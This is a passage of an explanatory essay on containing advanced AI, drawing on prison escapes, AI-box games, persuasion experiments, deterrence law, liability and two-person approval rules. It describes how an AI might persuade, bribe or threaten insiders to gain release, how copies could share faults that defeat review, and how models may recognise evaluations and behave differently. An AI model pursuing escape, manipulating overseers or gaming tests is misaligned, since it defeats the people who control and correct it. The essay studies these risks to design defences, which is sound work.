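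The security of one old method, the one-time pad, doesn't depend on any such conjecture. The sender combines the message with a random key that is just as long and never uses that key again. An eavesdropper can't tell the true message from any other of the same length, because some key would decrypt the scrambled text into each of them. Greater intelligence doesn't help, since the scrambled text alone doesn't contain the answer. People rarely use the method, because they have to deliver and protect as much key as they have messages to send.

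Encryption could help contain an AI by making a stolen model file unreadable, or by making chips obey only commands from someone with the right key. In both cases somebody must hold the key, and some program must use it. To run an encrypted model, for instance, the system normally has to decrypt the weights. An attacker who can't break the encryption will try the program or the keyholder instead. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people keep finding embarrassing flaws even in basic security software, and that an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail those in charge. They also repeat a report that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros for 15 years.

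They propose extending mathematical certainty from the codes to the software and hardware. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes great ingenuity, and they mention a proof checker only 300 lines long. A simple program could therefore check the work of a vastly more intelligent one and reject every false proof. This is the clearest case in which a simple system could constrain a much smarter one, at least on the question the proof addresses.

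A proof about a program covers only the property somebody wrote down, and it holds only if the chip works as specified. "This program harms nobody" is harder to state precisely than "nobody without a password can log in". Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their plan needs tools that did not exist in 2023. They also expect neural networks, the type of program behind current AI models, to be too messy to verify, so engineers would have to turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code.

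### The proof that no procedure can check every program

Alfonseca and colleagues show that no procedure can correctly determine, in a finite time and for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. They do this by linking the problem to a question that the mathematician Alan Turing settled in 1936. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that no wall can hold a superintelligence, but it is about inspecting programs.

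The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no general procedure can solve it for every program. Roughly, if a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The harm theorem follows in five steps.

1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists.
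2. Take any program T, and suppose that running T in isolation harms nobody.
3. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. Ask the harm checker about the new program. It will answer "harmful" if T eventually stops, and "harmless" if T runs forever.
5. The harm checker has now solved the halting problem for T. Since T could be any program, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all of them, the harm checker cannot exist.

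The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't depend on the program in step 3 being intelligent. The same theorem applies to the software in a washing machine if engineers can write any program they like for it. Alfonseca and colleagues bring in superintelligence by separately assuming that such a system could run any program and would have at least one way to harm people. They also note that people use smartphones every day without a formal guarantee that an app won't start a nuclear war.

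The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from showing that a particular program is safe. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) stress that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and that engineers can build a system from parts they have already proved safe. Engineers can also force a system to stop after a fixed number of steps, which removes the obstacle that Turing found. *Scientific Reports* published a peer-reviewed version as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

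If a program always stops and accepts only inputs of limited length, an inspector could in principle test every input, but in practice there are far too many. An input of 300 ones and zeros has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that checks each output as it appears and replaces any bad one with a harmless standard answer. The filter still needs a precise definition of a bad output, which they regard as the main difficulty. An agent that runs the model repeatedly also needs its own limit on the number of steps.

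In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied that this works only for a system that stays the same. He agrees that an inspector can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though the check may take an impractical amount of resources. If the system can rewrite itself without restriction, no general procedure can tell whether a safe version will produce another safe version. This result matters most for an AI that changes its own program. A developer who keeps the model file unchanged avoids part of the problem, although an agent's stored notes and tools can still change its behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that whether any particular system becomes unsafe is an empirical question that his theorem cannot settle.

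Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Keeping every program switched off would prevent all harm but would not meet this definition, because it would also stop harmless programs. In their 2016 preprint they called "such containment" impossible in principle. In the published 2021 version they changed this to "total containment", and also said that approximate checks might work with a very small error rate. Neither version rules out disconnecting a machine or cutting its power, which require no prediction of what its program would do.

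## Guards, and the pressure to let it out

A prison needs guards who can open its doors, just as an isolated computer needs people who can change its network settings. A prisoner who can't get through the wall may still bribe, frighten or persuade a guard to let him out. A clever prisoner has the most to gain from working on the guards, because they can change their minds.

### Guzmán's guards

Dámaso López was deputy director of security at Puente Grande, a maximum-security prison in Mexico, when he met Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán there in 1999. He testified at Guzmán's trial in New York that Guzmán sent him handwritten notes asking for clothes, shoes and a contraband phone, and gave him about $10,000 and a house worth 1.5 million pesos (CNN, 2019). According to Mexico News Daily's *Prison's former security chief recalls El Chapo's perks and bribes*, other officials also took bribes, and Guzmán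 received secret visits from his wife and brother.

López resigned in 2000 during a corruption inquiry. Guzmán escaped in a laundry cart the following year, and López denied any part in it. López then struggled to find work, and Guzmán offered him a job. López worked for him for about fifteen years, became godfather to one of Guzmán's daughters, and told the court that he loved him.

Police arrested Guzmán again in 2014 and held him at another maximum-security prison, Altiplano. López testified that Guzmán sent instructions out through his wife and a lawyer, and that his sons arranged for a tunnel from a nearby plot of land to his cell. The digging took months and was loud enough that other prisoners complained. Guzmán escaped through the tunnel in July 2015. López had accepted small favours as a guard in 1999, and fifteen years later, long after leaving that job, he was helping to plan this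 escape.

Said, whose essay compares AI systems with Guzmán in prison, writes that Guzmán bribed "nearly everyone" there, ordered the murder of a guard who tried to thwart him, and led his cartel through surrogates. López's testimony supports the claims that Guzmán bribed several officials and kept giving orders from prison, but it doesn't establish how many people took money or that he had a guard murdered.

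Bribery did not always work. After his arrest in 2016, Guzmán wanted to return to Altiplano, and his associates began looking for land near it. The trial claims listed by El Universal include a $2 million bribe to a national prison official for a transfer that never happened. Mexico extradited him in 2017, and OCCRP's *El Chapo Trial* (2018) reported that the United States had kept him in solitary confinement since then. He was presumably as clever and determined as before, but he had far fewer people to influence.

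### The tailor shop at Dannemora

Richard Matt and David Sweat, two convicted murderers, were not wealthy, but a prison employee helped them escape from the Clinton Correctional Facility in Dannemora, New York, in June 2015. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who ran the tailor shop, had become personally involved with them. She smuggled in hacksaw blades hidden in frozen hamburger meat, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* (2016). Police killed Matt and captured Sweat after a manhunt of about three weeks.

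The state's inspector general interviewed more than 170 witnesses and blamed the prison's management. WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016) reported that officers were supposed to search staff belongings routinely but did not. Sweat worked on his escape route under the prison on about 85 nights. Officers should have made more than 400 bed checks in that time, and a proper one could have exposed him. Officials had also failed to act on documented allegations about his relationship with Mitchell.

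The Associated Press reported that the inquiry also blamed complicit employees, so Mitchell was not alone. But corrupt staff could do so much largely because nobody was properly checking what they carried or whether the prisoners were in bed. A bag search could have exposed the blades no matter how devoted Mitchell was. Prisons can therefore limit what a corrupted guard can do, even if they can't prevent corruption. The danger from a corrupted engineer guarding an AI likewise depends on how much that engineer can do alone and unobserved.

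### Said's comparison, three years on

In 2023, Said argued that ordinary AI systems were less restricted than Guzmán was in his Mexican prison. He pointed out that published model weights could be copied, and that anyone on the internet could start a conversation with an AI, whereas Guzmán could talk to only a few outsiders. He added that the prison forbade inmates to read the internet, but AI systems had been trained on most of it and could search the rest.

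His point about conversation has become stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Said also expected companies to let AI systems start conversations themselves. Political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text exchanges with voters. His point about the internet still holds, since an agent with a web tool can open pages itself. The point about copying applies to only part of the industry. Several companies publish the weights of capable models, but the developers of the leading ones mostly keep theirs private.

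The trial evidence makes the prison look weaker than Said assumed. Guzmán checked his email on a phone he obtained at Puente Grande, despite the rules. At Altiplano, his wife and a lawyer were enough to organise a tunnel, so limiting a prisoner to a few contacts gives little protection if they are willing to carry orders. Said imagines an AI, which starts without a family or a cartel, bribing or threatening someone inside the company that uses it into becoming its first helper, then using that person to reach others.

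López's loyalty took years to build, and Guzmán remembered him throughout. A developer can interrupt an AI's long effort to win over a guard simply by not storing a record of it between sessions. That protection disappears when a product keeps notes on each user, which many customers want.

### Two hours with a gatekeeper

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, kept meeting people who were certain that no AI could talk them into releasing it, so he offered to play the AI himself. The first two people to accept were Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, according to *AI-Box Experiments*, his message to the SL4 mailing list (Yudkowsky, 2002). Each played the gatekeeper and typed messages to him in a private channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 for keeping him in, but both let him out.

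After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. He alone decides whether to release the AI, and may not consult a committee. If he asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary system. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

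Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games. He won the first and lost the other two, bringing his total to three wins in five. If the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent.

By then, people were also offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, far more than the $10 or $20 that the first two gave up. They seemed merely curious, whereas Russell and McFadzean had sincerely doubted that any AI could persuade them. Because the stakes and the people's attitudes changed together, nobody can tell which, if either, made him lose more often.

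Other people have repeated the game, with mixed results. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, so only one of the two was an escape. Tuxedage also found the rules lacking and wrote a modified set. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports another escape. At least one AI player has reported losing to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Nobody has a complete list of games, and escapes may be overreported because they make better stories than failed attempts.

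The secrecy rule is the main obstacle to learning more, because it prevents anyone from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. Yudkowsky wanted the rule so that doubters could not read the winning argument and insist that it would never have worked on them. A gatekeeper may have lost track of his reasons for refusing, or he may have decided that a surprising result would make people take the danger more seriously, which would be no reason to free a real AI. The players also chose to take part, and most of them probably found the subject absorbing.

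A single gatekeeper who can't sleep on the decision or ask a colleague is also a poor model of security. Yudkowsky suggested variants in which the AI would have to convince a committee, but said he had no time to run them himself. But the games also made the gatekeeper's job easier than guarding a much smarter AI would be, because a human played the AI and the gatekeeper had to hold out for only two hours.

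Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the players reported the outcomes honestly, the results refute the claim that a person who has firmly resolved to refuse will always refuse, since one counterexample is enough. They can't be used to estimate how often a trained guard would fail.

### Persuasion, measured

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected much better data. They registered their plans in advance and ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change produced by a chat unrelated to politics.

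The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the machines at persuasion. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The most successful persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
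|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | About 13.9 |

The coached debaters still lost to the AI, even though they had practised against it and seen what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

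The limited AI only tied with the coached debaters. Its messages were cut from 294 words to 55, about the length of theirs, and it waited about a minute and a half before each reply instead of answering almost at once. The number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from how fast and how much it wrote. Even with these limits, it was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

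The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7p.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, most of the effect had disappeared. Among those who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations.

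Unlike a prison officer or a security engineer, these participants were strangers with nothing at stake, and nobody had trained or paid them to refuse. Changing one's mind about a policy carries no penalty, and £1 is a small sum, but a guard who opens the door may lose his job or go to prison himself. Even if his opinion of the AI shifted by 14 points, he might well still be far from willing to release it. He would also know he was talking to an AI, which the participants were not told, though Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

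Other differences favour the AI. A guard may talk to it every day for years, and nobody has measured what repeated conversations do. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, notes that such a system doesn't tire or worry about its reputation, and can draft many replies before choosing the most persuasive. The persuasive effect fades over several months, but that gives little protection where a single act is enough, because the guard has to stay convinced only long enough to change a setting. The fading would matter more in a relationship like Guzmán's with López, which he had to keep up for years.

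The experiments therefore don't show how likely a guard is to give in, but they do give good reason not to rely on his ability to argue back. Operators could slow the AI's messages to a human pace and keep them short, or have guards watch its activity without talking to it. Requiring two people to approve any release would also help, since the AI would have to persuade both. Most of these measures also make the AI less useful, which puts a different kind of pressure on the people in charge.

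### When nobody needs to be tricked

Members of SL4 had discussed that pressure in June 2001, nine months before Yudkowsky's first game, in an exchange titled "Effective(?) AI Jail". Jimmy Wales proposed to enter the box for thirty minutes without a key, so that he could not let the AI out whatever it told him. He was prepared to fire all eleven rounds from his gun into its processor.

Carl Feynman agreed that it is easy to keep an AI in a box if nobody ever means to release it. But he thought a useful jail must have some way of letting the inmate out, and he told a story about how that would happen. The AI in the story is charming and never asks to leave. Its first visitor comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that saves her marriage. Others bring back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, then spiritual insights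 that start a mass movement, and finally the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia.

The visitors then return. The billionaire offers five billion dollars to have the AI run an investment fund, and the wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone. The mathematician hopes to correspond with it, the pharmacologist asks for a laboratory for it, and the spiritual leader's followers hold a vigil on the lawn. Even if the keeper refuses them all, his board of directors, the government, or an employee who has taken a backup tape may give in. Feynman deliberately left mind control out of his scenario. His argument can be set out in five steps.

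1. People run a confined AI because they want something from it.
2. Those who receive something valuable want more, and some of what they want requires wider access.
3. They know what they would gain, while the danger is uncertain and falls mostly on other people.
4. They can overrule the keeper, replace him or go round him.
5. So sooner or later somebody gives the AI wider access, although it has never asked for any.

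The second step is weaker than the story suggests. Once the proof and the formula are on paper, people can check and use them while the AI stays contained. Only some visitors, such as the billionaire, need the AI to act in the world. The fourth step is also uncertain, because people who stand to lose from a release can pressure the keeper too. And if a weaker, safer system can provide most of the benefit, customers have less reason to demand the dangerous one.

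Still, commercial practice in 2026 supports much of what Feynman expected. Huge numbers of people now talk to chatbots about their marriages and their equations, as the wife and the mathematician wanted to, and nobody had to hold a vigil to make this possible. Feynman imagined an AI that earned its release by behaving well in a box. Companies instead offered conversation to the public from the start, then began connecting their systems to email, files and payment accounts.

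### What an isolated agent is worth

How much of an agent's value depends on those connections varies with the work, and AI companies don't report their revenue in a way that would give a percentage. An isolated system can translate a contract or look for a proof with little loss, provided that someone gives it the documents. A programming agent can do much of its job on a separate copy of the software, and a person can then decide whether to install the result. But an agent that refunds customers or books flights is nearly worthless without access to live accounts. In one sense, nearly all of an agent's value depends on connections, because a model that can't use any tools is a chatbot rather than an agent.

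A company could keep the connections and have a person approve each action. Suppose a task takes an employee two hours, and an agent can do it in 60 actions. If someone spends 30 seconds checking each action, the checks take half an hour, and the company still saves an hour and a half. With 240 actions, the checks would take two hours and the company would save nothing. The more an agent can do by itself, the longer it takes to check every action, and the more tempting it becomes to stop checking.

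Companies can avoid most of the cost of checking by reviewing only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. Prisons make a similar choice when they let selected prisoners out for the day and keep the rest inside. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and they may judge an agent's message to a colleague harmless, even though Guzmán needed to send only a message.

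## Law, audits and divided authority

Most capable people are never imprisoned, and nobody searches their bags on the way to work. Finance directors can move millions of pounds, yet few steal any. Their banks and employers know who they are, so an irregular payment can be traced to them. They have salaries, houses and professional licences to lose. Colleagues and auditors see much of what they do, and large payments require somebody else's signature. Conscience also restrains many people, but law and accounting exist largely for the cases where it fails.

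A wall makes escape physically difficult, whereas law mostly leaves people able to commit an offence and relies on the threat of penalties to deter them. Law therefore depends much more on what the offender wants and what she stands to lose.

### When crime doesn't pay

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who weigh gains and losses like anyone else. In his model, a person commits an offence if she expects to benefit more from it than from using her time and money in another way.

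The simplest version uses the gain *g* from an offence, the probability *p* of being caught and convicted, and the penalty *f*, with *g* and *f* in the same units. An offender receives *g* if she gets away with it and *g* − *f* if she doesn't. On average she receives *g* − *pf*, so the law deters her when *pf* is greater than *g*. If *p* is 0.3 and *f* is 100, the expected penalty is 30. For a gain of 20, she would lose 10 on average by offending, so she should stay honest. If she learns to hide her tracks and halves *p* to 0.15, the expected penalty falls to 15 and she would gain 5 on average, so the law no longer deters her.

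This version assumes that she is indifferent to risk, so a 3 per cent chance of losing 1,000 deters her as much as a 30 per cent chance of losing 100. Real offenders seem to differ. Becker cites studies of seven American felonies, which found that offending usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment.

The penalty is also limited by how much the offender has to lose. If the offender in the example has only 50, the expected penalty is 15 and the law fails to deter her. Capable people usually have more to lose, and Becker points out that the same prison sentence costs more to someone who could earn more outside. Among humans, then, ability tends to raise the penalty even where it lowers the chance of getting caught.

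### How long clever insiders last

Employee fraud gives some idea of how quickly ordinary checks catch people. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the median loss was $104,000, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also found a typical duration of 12 months, based on 1,921 cases.

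Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* reports that a third of the frauds in the 2026 survey lasted less than six months, while 5 per cent lasted more than five years. The median loss was $40,000 for the first group and $1.12 million for the second. Like prison records, these figures omit the most successful offenders. ACFE links anti-fraud controls to smaller losses and quicker detection, although companies that adopt such controls may be better run in other ways.

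Companies can tolerate a year's delay because most thefts are small compared with the business, but intelligence agencies can tolerate less delay. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in counterintelligence, first sold secrets to the Soviet Union in 1979. He continued, with long breaks, until the FBI arrested him in February 2001, and received more than $1.4 million in cash, bank deposits and diamonds. He searched the FBI's own case database for signs that anyone suspected him. Meanwhile, his colleagues spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. They identified Hanssen only after buying a file on the spy from a former Russian intelligence officer.

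The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that Hanssen had gone undetected for so long more because of the FBI's poor internal security than because of any great cunning. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had raised suspicions about him in 1990, and nobody followed them up. As at Dannemora, a more careful organisation might have stopped him much sooner. Prison contained Hanssen far better than the FBI's audits had, and he spent most of his sentence at the federal supermax in Florence, where he was held until his death in 2023.

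### What could an AI lose?

Fines require property and prison sentences require a body with a limited lifespan, and an AI agent has neither. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) considers what would happen if the law treated a driverless car as a legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for any damage, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

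*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists penalties that might replace fines and prison. The authorities could disable, alter or destroy an agent, withdraw its registration, ban it from certain activities, or confiscate assets it controls. Kolt doubts that these penalties would be easy to apply. Developers may not want to build in penalties that would cost them business, and people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Even if they could, nobody knows whether the threat would deter it.

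Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more optimistic about deterrence. They argue that a penalty can work on an AI that feels nothing, as long as the AI has a goal the penalty would obstruct and the competence to take this into account. They built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change. The simulation shows that models respond to consequences described to them, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that might hide an offence or expect the court never to discover it.

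Copies make it much harder to deter a model without disrupting its users. Suppose 1,000 sessions of one model share a goal, and an offence by one of them advances that goal by 20 units. If the guilty session has a 30% chance of being closed, and its remaining work was worth 1 unit, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 units, far less than the gain. Closing all 1,000 sessions would raise the expected penalty to 300 units, which should deter them, but it would also interrupt everyone using the other 999.

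Whether it makes sense to punish all of them depends on what they want, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins. In one version, Betty doesn't care about Anna, and Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does, so punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. In another, each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, so Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give away her own property before a court can seize it. The court must treat the twins as two offenders in the first version and as one in the second. With AI agents, it would have to work out how the goals of thousands of sessions relate, even though some of those sessions might have ended months earlier.

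Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people and run by AIs. It could hold money and computing resources, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Every official act would need a secure digital certificate, so courts could trace the act to the company and its owners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a short account of the proposal, stresses that the company's listed assets could be legally confiscated. The AIs in charge would then have something to lose, and a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Badly run companies would waste their resources and disappear.

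The scheme supplies the real penalty that the deterrence condition requires, provided that AIs can get resources only through such companies. An AI that can steal computing time, or persuade someone to rent it on the AI's behalf, loses much less when a court empties the company's account. The scheme also lets AIs accumulate wealth so that a court can threaten to take it away. That wealth would help the AIs achieve their goals, including any that people disapproved of.

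### Sending the bill to the company

A simpler answer is to hold the developer or operator liable. A company has assets that can be seized, and its directors can lose their jobs or be imprisoned. Chesterman favours keeping responsibility with people for now, by making AI actions traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring proof that somebody can pay for potential harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to test its agents, limit their access and keep the off switch working.

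Arbel and colleagues answer that liability for the principal, the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts, leaves a gap. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, few people would be satisfied with a law that could punish only Walmart. The company may have had no way to foresee the crime, while the employee knew her plans and could have refrained. Operators of AI agents are often in Walmart's position, since they can't check every decision without losing the benefit of using an agent. One remedy is to make operators pay even when they took reasonable care, which would at least discourage them from using agents they can't predict.

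Existing law may also need to change. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the rule making employers liable for their staff applies only when an employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. If an AI cannot legally commit a tort, the rule does not make its employer liable for what it does. Legislators could fix this by having the law treat an AI's act as if a person had done it.

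Very large harms are a harder problem, because there is a limit to what a company can lose too. Suppose a company worth £10 billion has a new agent with a 1 per cent chance of causing £500 billion of damage. The expected damage is £5 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only £100 million. If it expects to earn £200 million, releasing the agent makes commercial sense, even though the public would be far better off if the company held it back. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though few insurers could pay £500 billion. If the harm were a loss of control, there might be nobody left to pay damages. Chesterman accepts that licensing, liability and sanctions all presume that the state can enforce them.

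### A second signature

Penalties come after the harm, so organisations also try to prevent one person from causing it. Under separation of duties, accountants divide a job so that nobody can both commit a theft and hide it. One employee orders the goods, another approves the payment, and a third checks the bank statement against the books. The stricter two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. For example, two officers must turn their keys to launch a missile.

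Nick Leeson ruined Barings, a British bank, in 1995 partly because the bank had not divided his duties in this way. He traded for it in Singapore and also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades, so he could hide his losses in an obscure account until they reached £827 million. A separate record-keeper would not have needed to be a better trader than Leeson to notice the losses.

A second person helps most when the two fail independently. If each of two managers would wrongly approve one fraudulent payment in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only one in 10,000. More generally, if each manager fails with probability *p* and their failures have a correlation *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). In this example, a correlation of only 0.1 raises that chance from one in 10,000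 to about one in 900.

| Correlation between the two failures | Chance that both approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Human colleagues are never fully independent. They may be friends, fear the same boss or take the same bribe, as several of Guzmán's guards did. Banks make some staff take uninterrupted holidays so that someone else handles their accounts. Still, two people have different upbringings, debts and weaknesses, so someone who wants to corrupt both has to find two approaches.

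Two copies of one model have the same weights, so a forged invoice that fools one will probably fool the other. A second copy does catch random errors, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, but it is much less useful against faults that both copies share. If the model has a goal that a bad payment would serve, both copies may approve the payment without bribing or even communicating with each other. Buying the second agent from a different supplier may not help much either. Kolt expects developers to build most agents on a few base models, the large models behind many products, so agents that look unrelated could make the same mistakes.

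Copies of a model don't always act as a single agent, however. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a model trained in one way to write code and in another to criticise it. If the model can tell which job it is doing, the writer and the critic may behave so differently that it is useful to think of them as two agents. Engineers can use this to make a reviewer stricter than the agent it reviews, though the reviewer may still miss problems the model never learned to detect.

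Operators can also measure how often two copies of a model make the same mistake, which is hard to do with people. They can send a thousand fraudulent invoices to both copies and count how many both approve. The result covers only the kinds of fraud that somebody thought to test. When a mistake would be disastrous, it is safer to require the second approval from a person, or from a simple program that checks a fixed rule, because neither is likely to fail for the same reason as the model.

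### Are smarter agents harder to govern?

Economists have studied delegation for decades as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands work to an agent who has his own interests and information. Patients hire surgeons and defendants hire lawyers who know far more than they do, and the arrangement usually works.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined people delegating more and more to AI systems until people had lost most of their influence over the future. The economist Robin Hanson objected that year that Christiano was in effect predicting an enormous failure of delegation. He said that the large literature on delegation did not show agents becoming harder to govern as they became smarter.

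Becker's condition helps show what would have to be true for Hanson to be wrong. Suppose an employer's only punishment is dismissal, and an employee could gain 20 by cheating, with a 0.3 chance of getting caught. He stays honest only if the job is worth at least 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67, more to him than his next best option. Economists call this premium an agency rent. If a cleverer employee can cut the chance of getting caught to 0.1, the premium has to rise to 200. If the employer then finds better inspectors who raise the chance back to 0.3, the premium falls back to 67. So intelligence makes an agent harder to govern when it improves concealment faster than the principal can improve inspection, or when it creates more profitable ways to cheat. Even then, the principal may be better off overall, because a cleverer agent also does better work.

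Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found little support for either side. Its models rarely pair a weak principal with a much more capable agent. Many assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas a very capable AI might do something nobody had considered. They also tend to assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the agent works for pay.

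Hanson replied that real employers overlook possibilities all the time. He argued that if such ignorance made a large difference, economists would have had good reason to model it, and that those who think AI is a special case should produce the models themselves. This is a fair answer about surgeons and lawyers, but economists developed this literature to explain dealings between humans. Like prison records, it offers little evidence about a far larger gap in ability. The lack of models of such ignorance doesn't support the fear that smarter agents are harder to govern, but it also provides very little reassurance.

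Christiano's scenario may not require AI agents to cheat more than human agents do. When a lawyer overcharges, the money stays with a person, who spends it among other people and remains subject to the courts. If AI agents did most of the world's work and each kept a modest share of the proceeds for its own purposes, then even without any large fraud, people could gradually lose control of resources.

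### Reading and rewriting the agent

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that AIs are easier to control than human employees. A developer can read and change every number in a model, while an employer has no such access to an employee's brain. Developers choose what an AI learns from and which of its actions to reward, and no law protects it from experiments that would be criminal on a person. The research is also cheaper, because a successful correction applies to every copy. A £20 million training method would be absurd for one employee, but spread across ten million AI sessions it costs £2 per session.

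These are real advantages, but a model's weights are easier to read than to understand. soreff's complaint in 2010, that a lie could hide among ten thousand subgoals, applies even more to a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Training also rewards whatever behaviour the tests measure. Kolt notes that current models often recognise when somebody is evaluating them and behave differently, so a developer who keeps correcting a model until it passes may partly be teaching it to recognise tests.

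Another difficulty is that users can talk a chatbot into breaking its developer's rules. An agent that obeys whoever spoke to it last is useless as a guard, even if optimists can reply that it is still under human control because it is doing what someone asked. If the weights are public or stolen, other people can rewrite the model as thoroughly as its developer can.

Belrose and Pope's argument depends on shaping the AI's mind correctly, which low-tech containment doesn't require. If they are right, AI may be safe for reasons that have little to do with prisons or auditors.

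### AIs on both sides of the law

Agents already do things that the law regulates, whether or not they ever count as legal persons. Kolt describes a company founder who has one agent research the market, another build a prototype and a third write the pitch to investors. The agents may break a website's terms of use, infringe a patent or mislead the investors. They may also need to sign contracts and go to court. Agents have no standing to sue, but they can already hire people through websites, so a person could sue on their behalf.

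Kolt doubts that threats alone will keep such agents honest. He considers an alternative that draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that many people obey the law because they think they ought to, and would do so even if nobody were watching. An agent with this attitude would respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt says it is an open question whether anyone can build such an agent, and that an agent might only appear to have the attitude. Even sincere obedience might not be enough, because legislators wrote existing laws for humans. Billions of agents could each make small, lawful decisions that together did great harm.

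AIs are also beginning to write and apply the law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed an ordinance about water meters that ChatGPT had drafted, and some American federal judges use AI for research and to help draft opinions. In future, agents might look for tax evasion or issue traffic fines, which in Becker's terms would raise the chance of getting caught. If an agent detected 99 per cent of offences, a penalty of 21 would deter a gain of 20, since 0.99 × 21 is about 20.8. Machines that watch other machines could therefore make small penalties effective. But Kolt warns that enforcement on this scale would also catch people protesting against unjust laws, and would give enormous power to whoever controlled the agents.

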